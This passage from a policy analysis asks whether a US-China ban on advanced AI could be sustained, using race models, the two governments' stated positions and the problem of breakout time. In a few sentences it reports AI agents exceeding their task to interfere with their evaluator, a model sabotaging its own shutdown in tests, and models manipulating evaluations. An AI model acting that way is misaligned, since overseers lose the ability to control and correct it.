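| c = 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

If c is 10, each country gains by accelerating, whether or not the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 46, so it does better to hold back as long as the other does too.

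The loss c is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 160 would put c at the threshold of 16.

The threshold falls if accelerating does little to improve a country's chance of winning. With x at 0.45, the threshold is only 4, so even a mild danger makes restraint stable. If accelerating guaranteed victory, the threshold would be 40. A lead that fades quickly or brings no military dominance also lowers the threshold, because the country that comes second loses less. However, a country that kept to a ban could not adopt its rival's AI at all, which would reduce B. With B at 0, the threshold rises from 16 to 20.

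### Why racing is the best reply to a racer

In both rows of the table, a country whose rival accelerates gets 16 more by accelerating too. The size of c makes no difference, because the country bears it either way. Its rival has already exposed both of them to the danger, so the country's choice affects only who comes first.

A high c therefore makes a ban possible but not secure. A country should hold back only if it thinks the probability *p* that its rival will also hold back is greater than 16/c. Governments that fear AGI more need less trust to keep an agreement. A country must be more than 80 percent sure of its rival if c is 20, 53 percent if c is 30, and only 16 percent if c is 100.

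This reasoning assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations. Suppose instead that each country loses 30 if one of them accelerates and 50 if both do. A country facing a racer then gets 14 by holding back and only 10 by joining in. It does better by holding back whenever a second racer would add more than 16 to its loss. Such an increase is plausible if competition makes each side take fewer precautions, but less plausible if the first project is already reckless.

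### Adding a leader and a laggard

The two countries in the RAND model are identical, but Roussel and colleagues model a race to superintelligence in which one state may be ahead. Each state chooses to race or pause.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and national wealth, and is 0 when the states are level. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a C of 3 means that losing control would be three times as bad as winning safely would be good. Racing safety, s, is the chance that a state that races and wins keeps control of its system. They set s at 0.85, which means a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and assume that a state that pauses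 faces no such risk.

The last variable, σ, is technological uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much the race depends on luck.

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^k, where k = (1 − s)/σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, k is 1.5 and the odds improve by a factor of about 4.5. Two evenly matched states would each have a 50 percent chance if they made the same choice, but a state that raced alone would have an 82 percent chance.

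Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state does better to pause against a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−k)) × r − 1

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^k − 1) × r − 1

r is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) for the leader and 1 minus that number for the laggard. Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage and the rival's strength.

At parity (r = 0.5), with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does, so both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

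| W | σ | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. So does a race whose outcome depends more on luck, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

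Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In Preemption, only racing is stable. In Trust, racing and pausing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. In Subversion, which requires the states to be unequal, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The RAND model has nothing like Safe Harmony, because one hasty country imposes the full cost on both, whoever wins. In the model with Safe Harmony, only the winner's safety matters, so a state that pauses and still wins removes the danger. At parity, a state that pauses has an 18 percent chance of beating one that races. If catastrophe would be bad enough, that chance of a safe win is worth more to the state than the better odds of winning it would get by racing.

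### Why a laggard may defect when the leader would not

Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader then has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If only the leader races, its chance rises to 97 percent, a gain of only 9 points. If only the laggard races, its chance rises from 12 to 38 percent.

The laggard benefits more than the leader from racing alone, and it also adds less risk. Its unsafe system threatens the world only if it wins, so racing alone creates about a 6 percent risk of catastrophe (a 38 percent chance of winning times a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins). A leader that raced alone would create a risk of nearly 15 percent.

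With this gap, the leader would always pause if it knew the laggard would too. But the laggard races against a pausing leader if C is below about 3.6. If C is below 1.4, the leader races in response. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and lets the laggard race, because it would probably win anyway and doesn't want to add to the danger. Above 3.6, both pause.

When two states are unequal, the laggard is thus more likely to break the ban. Evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C passes 1.6, but this unequal pair needs a C of 3.6. The pair's one advantage is that once C is high enough for the laggard to comply, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome, because the leader no longer needs assurance that the laggard will pause too.

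A very weak laggard is a less serious problem than the thresholds suggest. At a gap of 0.5, it would race for any C below about 4, even though racing raises its chance of winning only from under 1 percent to about 3 percent. It would do so because the model includes no development costs, sanctions or other penalties for racing. A penalty worth 3 percent of a safe win would deter it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also gives the leading and following countries separate payoffs for cooperating, breaking out, fighting a contested race and waiting while the rival advances. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with a simplified AI race in which players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. It also calculates what players should do if each must commit to always being safe or always being unsafe.

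Those calculations produce the same three zones as the parity case, but at much higher risks. Only unsafe development is stable when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 percent. Both choices are stable between 52 and 92 percent, and only safe development is stable above that. The thresholds are so high because a disaster in this game takes away the unsafe player's winnings but does not harm the safe player. If a loss of control hurt everyone far more than losing the race would, safe development would be stable at much lower risks.

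### If nobody builds the technology

In both the RAND model and the model by Roussel and colleagues, one side still builds the technology when both hold back. In the first, the countries proceed at a baseline pace until one of them has AGI. In the second, the states "pause", but one of them still wins the race, with a system that is certain to be safe. Both models fit an agreement to develop AI carefully, or a moratorium that ends in safe development, better than they fit a permanent ban.

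Under a permanent ban, a lone defector has no competitor, so it is sure to come first if it finishes before the others restart. A complier that builds nothing cannot win and replace a dangerous system with a safe one. Safe Harmony therefore disappears, and racing is again the best reply to a racer unless the complier can stop the project by other means.

The defector's certain victory also makes mutual compliance harder to sustain. With W at 1 and a 15 percent risk, a lone defector's expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, the same as an even chance of a safe win, a state does better by defecting as long as C is below about 2.3. If that world is worth 0, the threshold is about 5.7. Both thresholds are higher than the 1.6 in the original model.

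The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models this kind of ban. If neither side builds superintelligence, each side's payoff is 0. A side that builds it loses control of it with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise, the builder gains V and the other side loses V. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first.

Breaking the ban alone is worth (1 − q)V − qD on average. This is negative, so that a state prefers to comply with a complying rival, if

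q > V/(V + D)

If losing control would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, the risk of losing control has to exceed 50 percent before the expected harm of breaking the ban outweighs the expected benefit. If losing control would be 9 times as bad, the risk has to exceed 10 percent, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, D has to be at least 5.7 times V, which matches the higher of the two thresholds above.

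The damage from losing the race doesn't appear in this condition, so fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But the greater that damage, the more confident a state must be that its rival will comply before it should comply itself. With a 15 percent risk and D at 9 times V, a state should comply if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will. If losing the race were three times as bad as winning is good, it would have to be 77 percent sure.

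### How much the numbers can bear

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent risk themselves after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose results vary widely. The median forecast for the chance of human extinction is often around 5 percent. In surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes comparable in severity to extinction. None of these surveys measured how much safer a paused programme would be than a racing one, which is the figure required for the model.

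A higher risk makes an agreed pause easier to keep but gives a state less reason to pause alone. At parity, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a 5 percent risk makes mutual pausing stable when C is above about 2.9, and pausing against a racer worthwhile when C is above about 5.2. With a 30 percent risk, those thresholds are 0.6 and 21. They move in opposite directions because the model assumes that a racer that gives up more safety also moves faster. In practice, a state can be reckless without being fast, so a higher risk may do less to weaken the case for pausing alone.

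Both models also assume that the two states estimate the danger equally. Suppose instead that, in the RAND example, one country thinks the harm from haste would be 10 and the other thinks it would be 30. The first country will accelerate whatever the other does. The second would rather hold back, but if it knows what its rival believes, it will accelerate too. An agreement between two states can therefore fail because one government doubts the danger, even if the other is deeply worried.

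Roussel and colleagues expect such differences in belief to matter but leave them for later work. They argue that the perceived danger has been rising and that a moratorium may be closer to states' interests than people assume. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. This affiliation is a reason to check the paper's assumptions, but the algebra is correct regardless of the authors' motives.

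Governments also make this choice more than once, and Abraham and colleagues have a second version of their model for repeated decisions.

### The dispute over which game applies

Most of these models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that teams take greater risks when they know more about one another. This suggests that inspectors under a ban should confirm that no prohibited work is under way, but should not reveal who would be ahead if a race began.

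*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with these payoffs: a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the enmity, and a disaster is worth 0. Between complete enemies, losing is therefore as bad as a disaster, which is why the model leaves little room for a halt. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be many times worse, which makes a stable pause possible in their model.

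*Some Simple Economics of AGI* presents the arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. A state that slows down for safety therefore loses security if its rival doesn't slow down too. But the formula leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do, so no amount of danger could make restraint worthwhile. The paper justifies this omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a future one. A government with the same priorities would probably break a ban.

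Katzke and Futerman start from assumptions that supporters of racing usually accept, but reach the opposite conclusion. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. A state about to gain such an advantage would be an intolerable threat to its nuclear-armed rivals, who might attack its data centres before it finished building the superintelligence. The state could avoid that danger if its rivals could steal its research and keep up, but then it would not gain the advantage it was racing for.

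Loss of control is also most dangerous under these assumptions. A system that could defeat every other army could defeat its owner's. AI would also have to improve very quickly to produce such a lead, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, making a coup much easier. An American project might therefore end democracy in the United States even if it was meant to protect it.

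Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In their illustration, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side, defecting alone is worth 2, mutual defection is worth 1, and cooperating alone is worth 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than one in nine likely to do the same. They argue that verification could therefore be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

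In another example from the same paper, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival should then build, since 10 percent is the smaller risk. Restraint would be the better choice only if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent. The United States would therefore need to be more than 90 percent sure that China would comply, compared with 11 percent in the other example. The required quality of verification depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

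The argument also depends on whose interests count. A ruler who expected to control the superintelligence personally might see concentrated power as a reason to build it. A secret project might avoid attack for as long as it stayed secret. The argument is weakest for AI that would be very useful but would not give military dominance, because rivals would have less reason to go to war over it and losing control of it would do less damage.

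Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues more generally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people who are clearly racing may still be wrong to think that speed is in their interest.

### Whether shared ruin deters anyone

David Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University, argues that shared danger would not stop a race that had already begun. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats deploying AGI as a real option, an investment that its owner can delay but not reverse. Uncertainty usually makes waiting more valuable, but Tan finds that waiting loses this added value when a rival can deploy first and a failure would ruin everyone.

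In this model, AGI is worth V if it is safe, which it is with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. The state that deploys first also pays an investment cost I, and the follower receives a share S of the value. Their average payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead if V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). When V is between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

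For example, suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 200 and the follower gets no share of V. A state prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5, but it expects a net gain from leading only once V passes 62.5. If V is 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each state rushes to lead. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 12.5 but raises the upper limit to about 263, so a greater danger enlarges the suicide region without slowing the race.

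Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that doesn't attack normally survives. With AGI, waiting doesn't protect a state from a rival's mistake. Tan also contrasts it with the RAND model, which describes a choice made before the race begins.

Tan's calculation leaves out the outcome a ban is meant to secure, in which neither state deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, both states would prefer it to leading when V is 50. Each would still race if it expected the other to deploy, so the suicide region is an assurance game. Above the upper limit, each state would prefer deploying alone to mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, greater danger widens the range of cases in which a ban could hold, provided each state believes the other will comply.

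Tan partly accepts this, agreeing that reliable monitoring could let a state stop racing while its rival was still far from AGI. But the same monitoring could cause a panic near the end of the race, if a lagging state learned that its rival was about to deploy and rushed out an unsafe system of its own. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs.

A worried government may even race harder if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. With D at 200, a state that expects its own AGI to be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7 gains an extra 20 from going first. This "saviour premium" exceeds the investment cost of 10, so the state would rather deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. The premium grows with D. Two governments that both fear catastrophe and each think the other is more careless could therefore find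 it very hard to stop.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44 percent of the value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together, and an equal split would eliminate the advantage of going first. Penalizing only the leader would also work, but the penalty would have to be 2D to prevent all premature deployment. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral that large against global ruin, and suggests smaller penalties for deploying AGI without a safety certificate. Both remedies need an authority that can enforce them against the winner, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could probably ignore any such authority.

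### Governments that doubt the danger

A government that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to comply with any of these agreements. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, on why deterrence would not change this. Ash argues that making AGI is the same action as "firing" it, whereas a state can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation without using them. A state that kept to a ban therefore could not respond to a rival that had secretly built AGI. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

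The post replies that the 50 percent threshold applies only if doom is no worse than winning is good. For a government that considers extinction 20 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is nearly 5 percent, so Ash's argument holds if that government puts the risk at 1 percent but fails if it puts the risk at 10 percent. One reader objected that winning might be worth much more than the post assumes, for instance to a leader who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing. The post's author answered that government leaders are not yet thinking about life extension.

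Doubt is most reasonable if the ban is broad. Hundreds of millions of people already use the kind of AI it would forbid, so a government would see little risk of catastrophe in keeping it. With c close to 0, even a modest economic or military gain makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and they defend only a treaty on superintelligence.

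Under a freeze, a defector could exceed the limit a little at a time. Each step might add a useful capability and only a small risk, so it could look worthwhile even to a government that would never choose to go straight to superintelligence.

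## What Washington and Beijing believe they would gain or lose

A government decides whether to comply with an AI ban based on its own estimates of AI's benefits and dangers, even if those estimates are wrong. It also has to guess what its rival believes, because a rival that sees little danger in AI will probably break the ban.

These guesses can defeat a ban that both governments want. In the RAND model, a country that puts the cost of haste at 30, against a threshold of 16, should hold back only if it is more than 53 percent sure that its rival will too. Suppose both governments put the cost at 30, but each thinks there is only a 70 percent chance that the other is equally worried. An unworried rival would accelerate, and even a worried one might, because it has doubts about the other side too. If each government thinks a worried rival has a 70 percent chance of holding back, it puts the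 overall chance that its rival holds back at 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so both accelerate. If both figures were 75 percent, the overall chance would be 56 percent and both would hold back.

Outsiders have to infer what the American and Chinese governments believe. Speeches are weak evidence, since a government that planned to cheat would also praise restraint. Spending and conduct are better evidence because they require a government to give something up, although they usually have more than one explanation.

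### The American position

American officials usually describe AI as a race that the United States is winning and must not lose. In clips included in Brookings' June 2026 podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

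The largest American cloud companies will spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* Most of this money is private, so it is better evidence of what investors expect from AI than of what the government expects.

In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it worried that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone until the department reversed the decision. The order showed that Washington was willing to interrupt a leading company's business over a danger it took seriously. But Washington was worried about foreign misuse, and it responded by trying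 to keep the AI in American hands. To support a ban, it would have to believe that the AI was too dangerous for Americans as well.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier". He was worried that AI was speeding up AI research, and pointed to an incident in which AI agents had gone beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. He also wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes three levels of action in his proposal: inside the leading companies, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slowdown that month.

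This proposal was much milder than a freeze or a halt, because companies would keep improving their models, but more slowly. The companies had other reasons to like it. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, and Mahmood suspects that a safety agreement could give AI companies an excuse to cut expensive investment. Wagman once thought it fair to ask whether the safety concerns served competitive interests, but finds that much harder to believe after Amodei's essay and a public resignation from Anthropic.

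Trump first responded on 14 September by calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Ten days later he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Read literally, that describes a freeze on AI capabilities, but The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took it to mean that Trump still opposed guardrails.

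On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but they did not promise to slow down. The accord has no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

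An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The administration uses the term for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, so an American official who talks about controlling super intelligence may mean AI in general rather than AI that far surpasses human abilities.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In two months he had become much more open to AI safeguards, but his opposition to giving other countries a say in them had hardly changed.

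Mahmood writes that some US policymakers want to extend the American lead, now a matter of months, by up to two years so that they can negotiate from a stronger position. They hope tighter export controls would convince Beijing to accept a deal soon, before the terms got worse. Mahmood gives no source for this, so it may be the view of only a few officials. But it fits the government's conduct. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

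The strategy could backfire. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap makes the weaker state more likely to defect, because it has more to gain by racing alone. Beijing may also expect its position to improve. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between the two countries' models narrowed during three years of American chip controls, while Bessent believes Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If each government expects to be in a stronger position later, neither has much reason to sign now.

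### What the two governments agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

| Meeting | What officials announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | Which incidents would count, and what each side would tell the other |
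| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI, and human involvement in military decisions that use it | What the guardrails are, and how the military understanding would work |

Washington and Beijing described their September agreement in different terms. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The State Council, China's cabinet, announced the same dialogue as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is trivial for a hotline, but a treaty would need both countries to use the same words for what it prohibits.

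The military understanding is vaguer still. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but later says only that they should be involved in launching a "major military operation". The first would cover the selection of every target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a war. The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice.

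Neither meeting limited what either country may build. A state can keep humans in charge of its weapons and still race to superintelligence, so these agreements are weak evidence of whether it would accept any of the three kinds of ban. They do let officials tell one another what they fear, though that can take a long time. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* describes the careful and often halting dialogue that preceded that statement. Non-governmental experts kept the dialogue going under administrations of both American parties.

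### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chinese leaders speak of AI as something both countries must control. Xi said in Washington that AI should remain "always under human control". *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026), an account of the visit by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he also urged the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". China objects to American export controls on chips, so Xi had an obvious commercial reason for that appeal.

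China's top spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule and the country's political stability, according to Mahmood. The party may therefore want to control AI even if it thinks human extinction is very unlikely. But it could address the threat to its rule without a treaty, by supervising Chinese companies and censoring their chatbots.

China's plans focus mostly on putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Karson Elmgren of RAND says in The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* that the government is more focused on "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading" than on AI that surpasses human thinking. China also spends less on AI than the United States, partly because export controls keep it from buying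 all the chips it might want. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that China would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI that year, more than half of it government money.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the clearest sign that China is not sprinting to AGI is that Beijing discouraged its own AI companies from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington approved limited exports of it. The H200 was better than the Chinese chips available to those companies, but Beijing wanted them to buy from Chinese manufacturers. Bessent confirmed in November that China had ordered few H200s. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought it would be decisive, would have wanted every chip it could get.

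But a state that plans to race later, or to break a treaty, would have reason to act the same way, because it needs a supply of chips that its rivals cannot cut off. The H200 decision is therefore good evidence that China is not racing now, but weak evidence about what it would do under a ten-year ban.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that China already regulates AI. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a model to the public, and companies had done this for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. This answers the American complaint that China would never restrain its own industry. But the rules don't limit how capable a model may be, and they apply only to public services, so a secret government laboratory would not have to register anything.

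Chinese companies are also more ambitious than official plans suggest. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. The government could quickly adopt those goals if it came to believe they were achievable and the United States was close to reaching them.

### The case that Beijing would sign and cheat

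Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat. Courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, they say, but the Chinese Communist Party stands above the law and could have its own laboratories ignore it. A treaty with equal terms would therefore bind only the United States. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else down while it speeds up would help it catch up.

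Dodge and Hochberg see no chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocratic states. As evidence, they cite earlier arms treaties that Germany and the Soviet Union broke, and China's record of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. A few months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, software, cloud computing and talent, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

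They believe that China would do best by breaking the ban while the United States complied, and that the United States could not break it secretly. If they are right, more trust would only make the American position worse.

Dodge and Hochberg have stronger evidence of China's past conduct than of its motives. Spying and unfair trade practices show that Beijing breaks rules when it expects to profit, but not that it would expect to profit from secretly building superintelligence, which, unlike stealing data, could endanger China itself. Dodge and Hochberg describe this danger but leave it out of China's calculation. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI is developing, in layman's terms, "a mind of its own". Chinese leaders who read the same results might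 decide that cheating would endanger them too.

American law would also reassure Beijing less than the argument assumes. A law-abiding state can still withdraw from a treaty, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the treaty limiting missile defences. Wagman points out that Chinese leaders would have every reason to break the ban if they held their developers back while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing. An analyst writing for China-US Focus explains that many Chinese see formal cooperation on sensitive technology as more risky than beneficial when distrust is so deep. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, proposes managing shared risks separately from the competition over capabilities. That could work for an incident hotline, but a ban limits the capabilities themselves.

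Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strongest against a broad ban or a freeze, which would forbid AI that is useful and fairly safe. It is weaker against a halt on superintelligence, if both governments fear losing control of it. China would also find it hard to win by cheating while it is short of chips. According to Mahmood, China produces only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, and most of what it uses comes from smuggled American chips or chips it accesses remotely.

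### Whether a government that understood the danger would defect

MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, including the people who build it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood this would have no reason to defect. Its leaders would want to join a treaty and help enforce it because they would fear for their own lives. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even North Korea, which broke international rules to build nuclear weapons, has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die.

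Believing that ruin was nearly certain would also remove most of the fear that makes states race. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, joining a rival's race is worth (1 − q)V more than staying out, where q is the chance of losing control and V is the value of winning. That difference is 0.95V if q is 5 percent but only 0.01V if q is 99 percent, because the rival then has almost no chance of winning. Governments with MIRI's beliefs would therefore need very little trust in each other to stay out of a race.

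In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might break the ban if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they argue that the true odds are nothing like this. They also propose that the great powers warn any state that doubts this that those powers would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival.

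Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds if governments accept their estimate of the risk, but governments may never accept it. No experiment can measure the risk from a system that nobody has built, and a disaster large enough to convince everyone might come too late. A government can also accept that the danger is real and still trust its own engineers to avoid it. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly said anything close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Xinhua reported that Trump told Xi in September that AI bears on the future of humanity. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had called fears of extinction a hoax.

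Public worry has grown faster than expert worry. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. By September 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to a Quinnipiac poll described in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Among AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Those surveys predate the AI systems and incidents of 2026, so researchers may now be more worried.

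None of these people decides whether a country complies with a ban. American voters can make a treaty more attractive to a president who doubts the danger, because signing it would be popular. That pressure could fade after an election or a recession, and it is weaker in China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections.

Wagman suggests an agreement that the two governments could sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid increase in AI doing AI research by itself, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations. If the signs appeared before safeguards were ready, both countries would pause specified kinds of development. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary could sign and expect to lose little, since it would expect the pause never to happen, while a worried government would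 get the protection it wanted.

The difficulty is that the country whose AI showed the signs would probably be in the lead, and would have to stop just as its AI was becoming most valuable. It could argue that the evaluations were wrong, or hide the results. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that even governments that distrust each other would comply.

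## Whether rivals could detect a violation and respond in time

Even a government that sees little danger in AI may comply with a ban if it expects other states to catch it cheating early enough to act. A ban can deter cheating if the other parties can detect prohibited work and complete their response within the breakout time, which is how long a defector needs to get from starting that work to reaching a decisive capability.

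### The race between discovery and breakout

If a defector needs 18 months to finish its project and inspectors find it after 8, complying nations that take 6 months to respond will finish with 4 months to spare. If inspectors don't find it until 14 months have passed, the same response will come 2 months too late.

How much detection helps the compliers also depends on how they respond. If they stop the defector, for example by getting its data centre shut down, its lead stops growing and the ban can continue. If they only restart their own programmes, the defector keeps working. In the first example they would start 14 months late, and the gap could keep widening if AI speeds up AI research. A ban that relies on restarting therefore needs much earlier detection than one whose members can stop the project.

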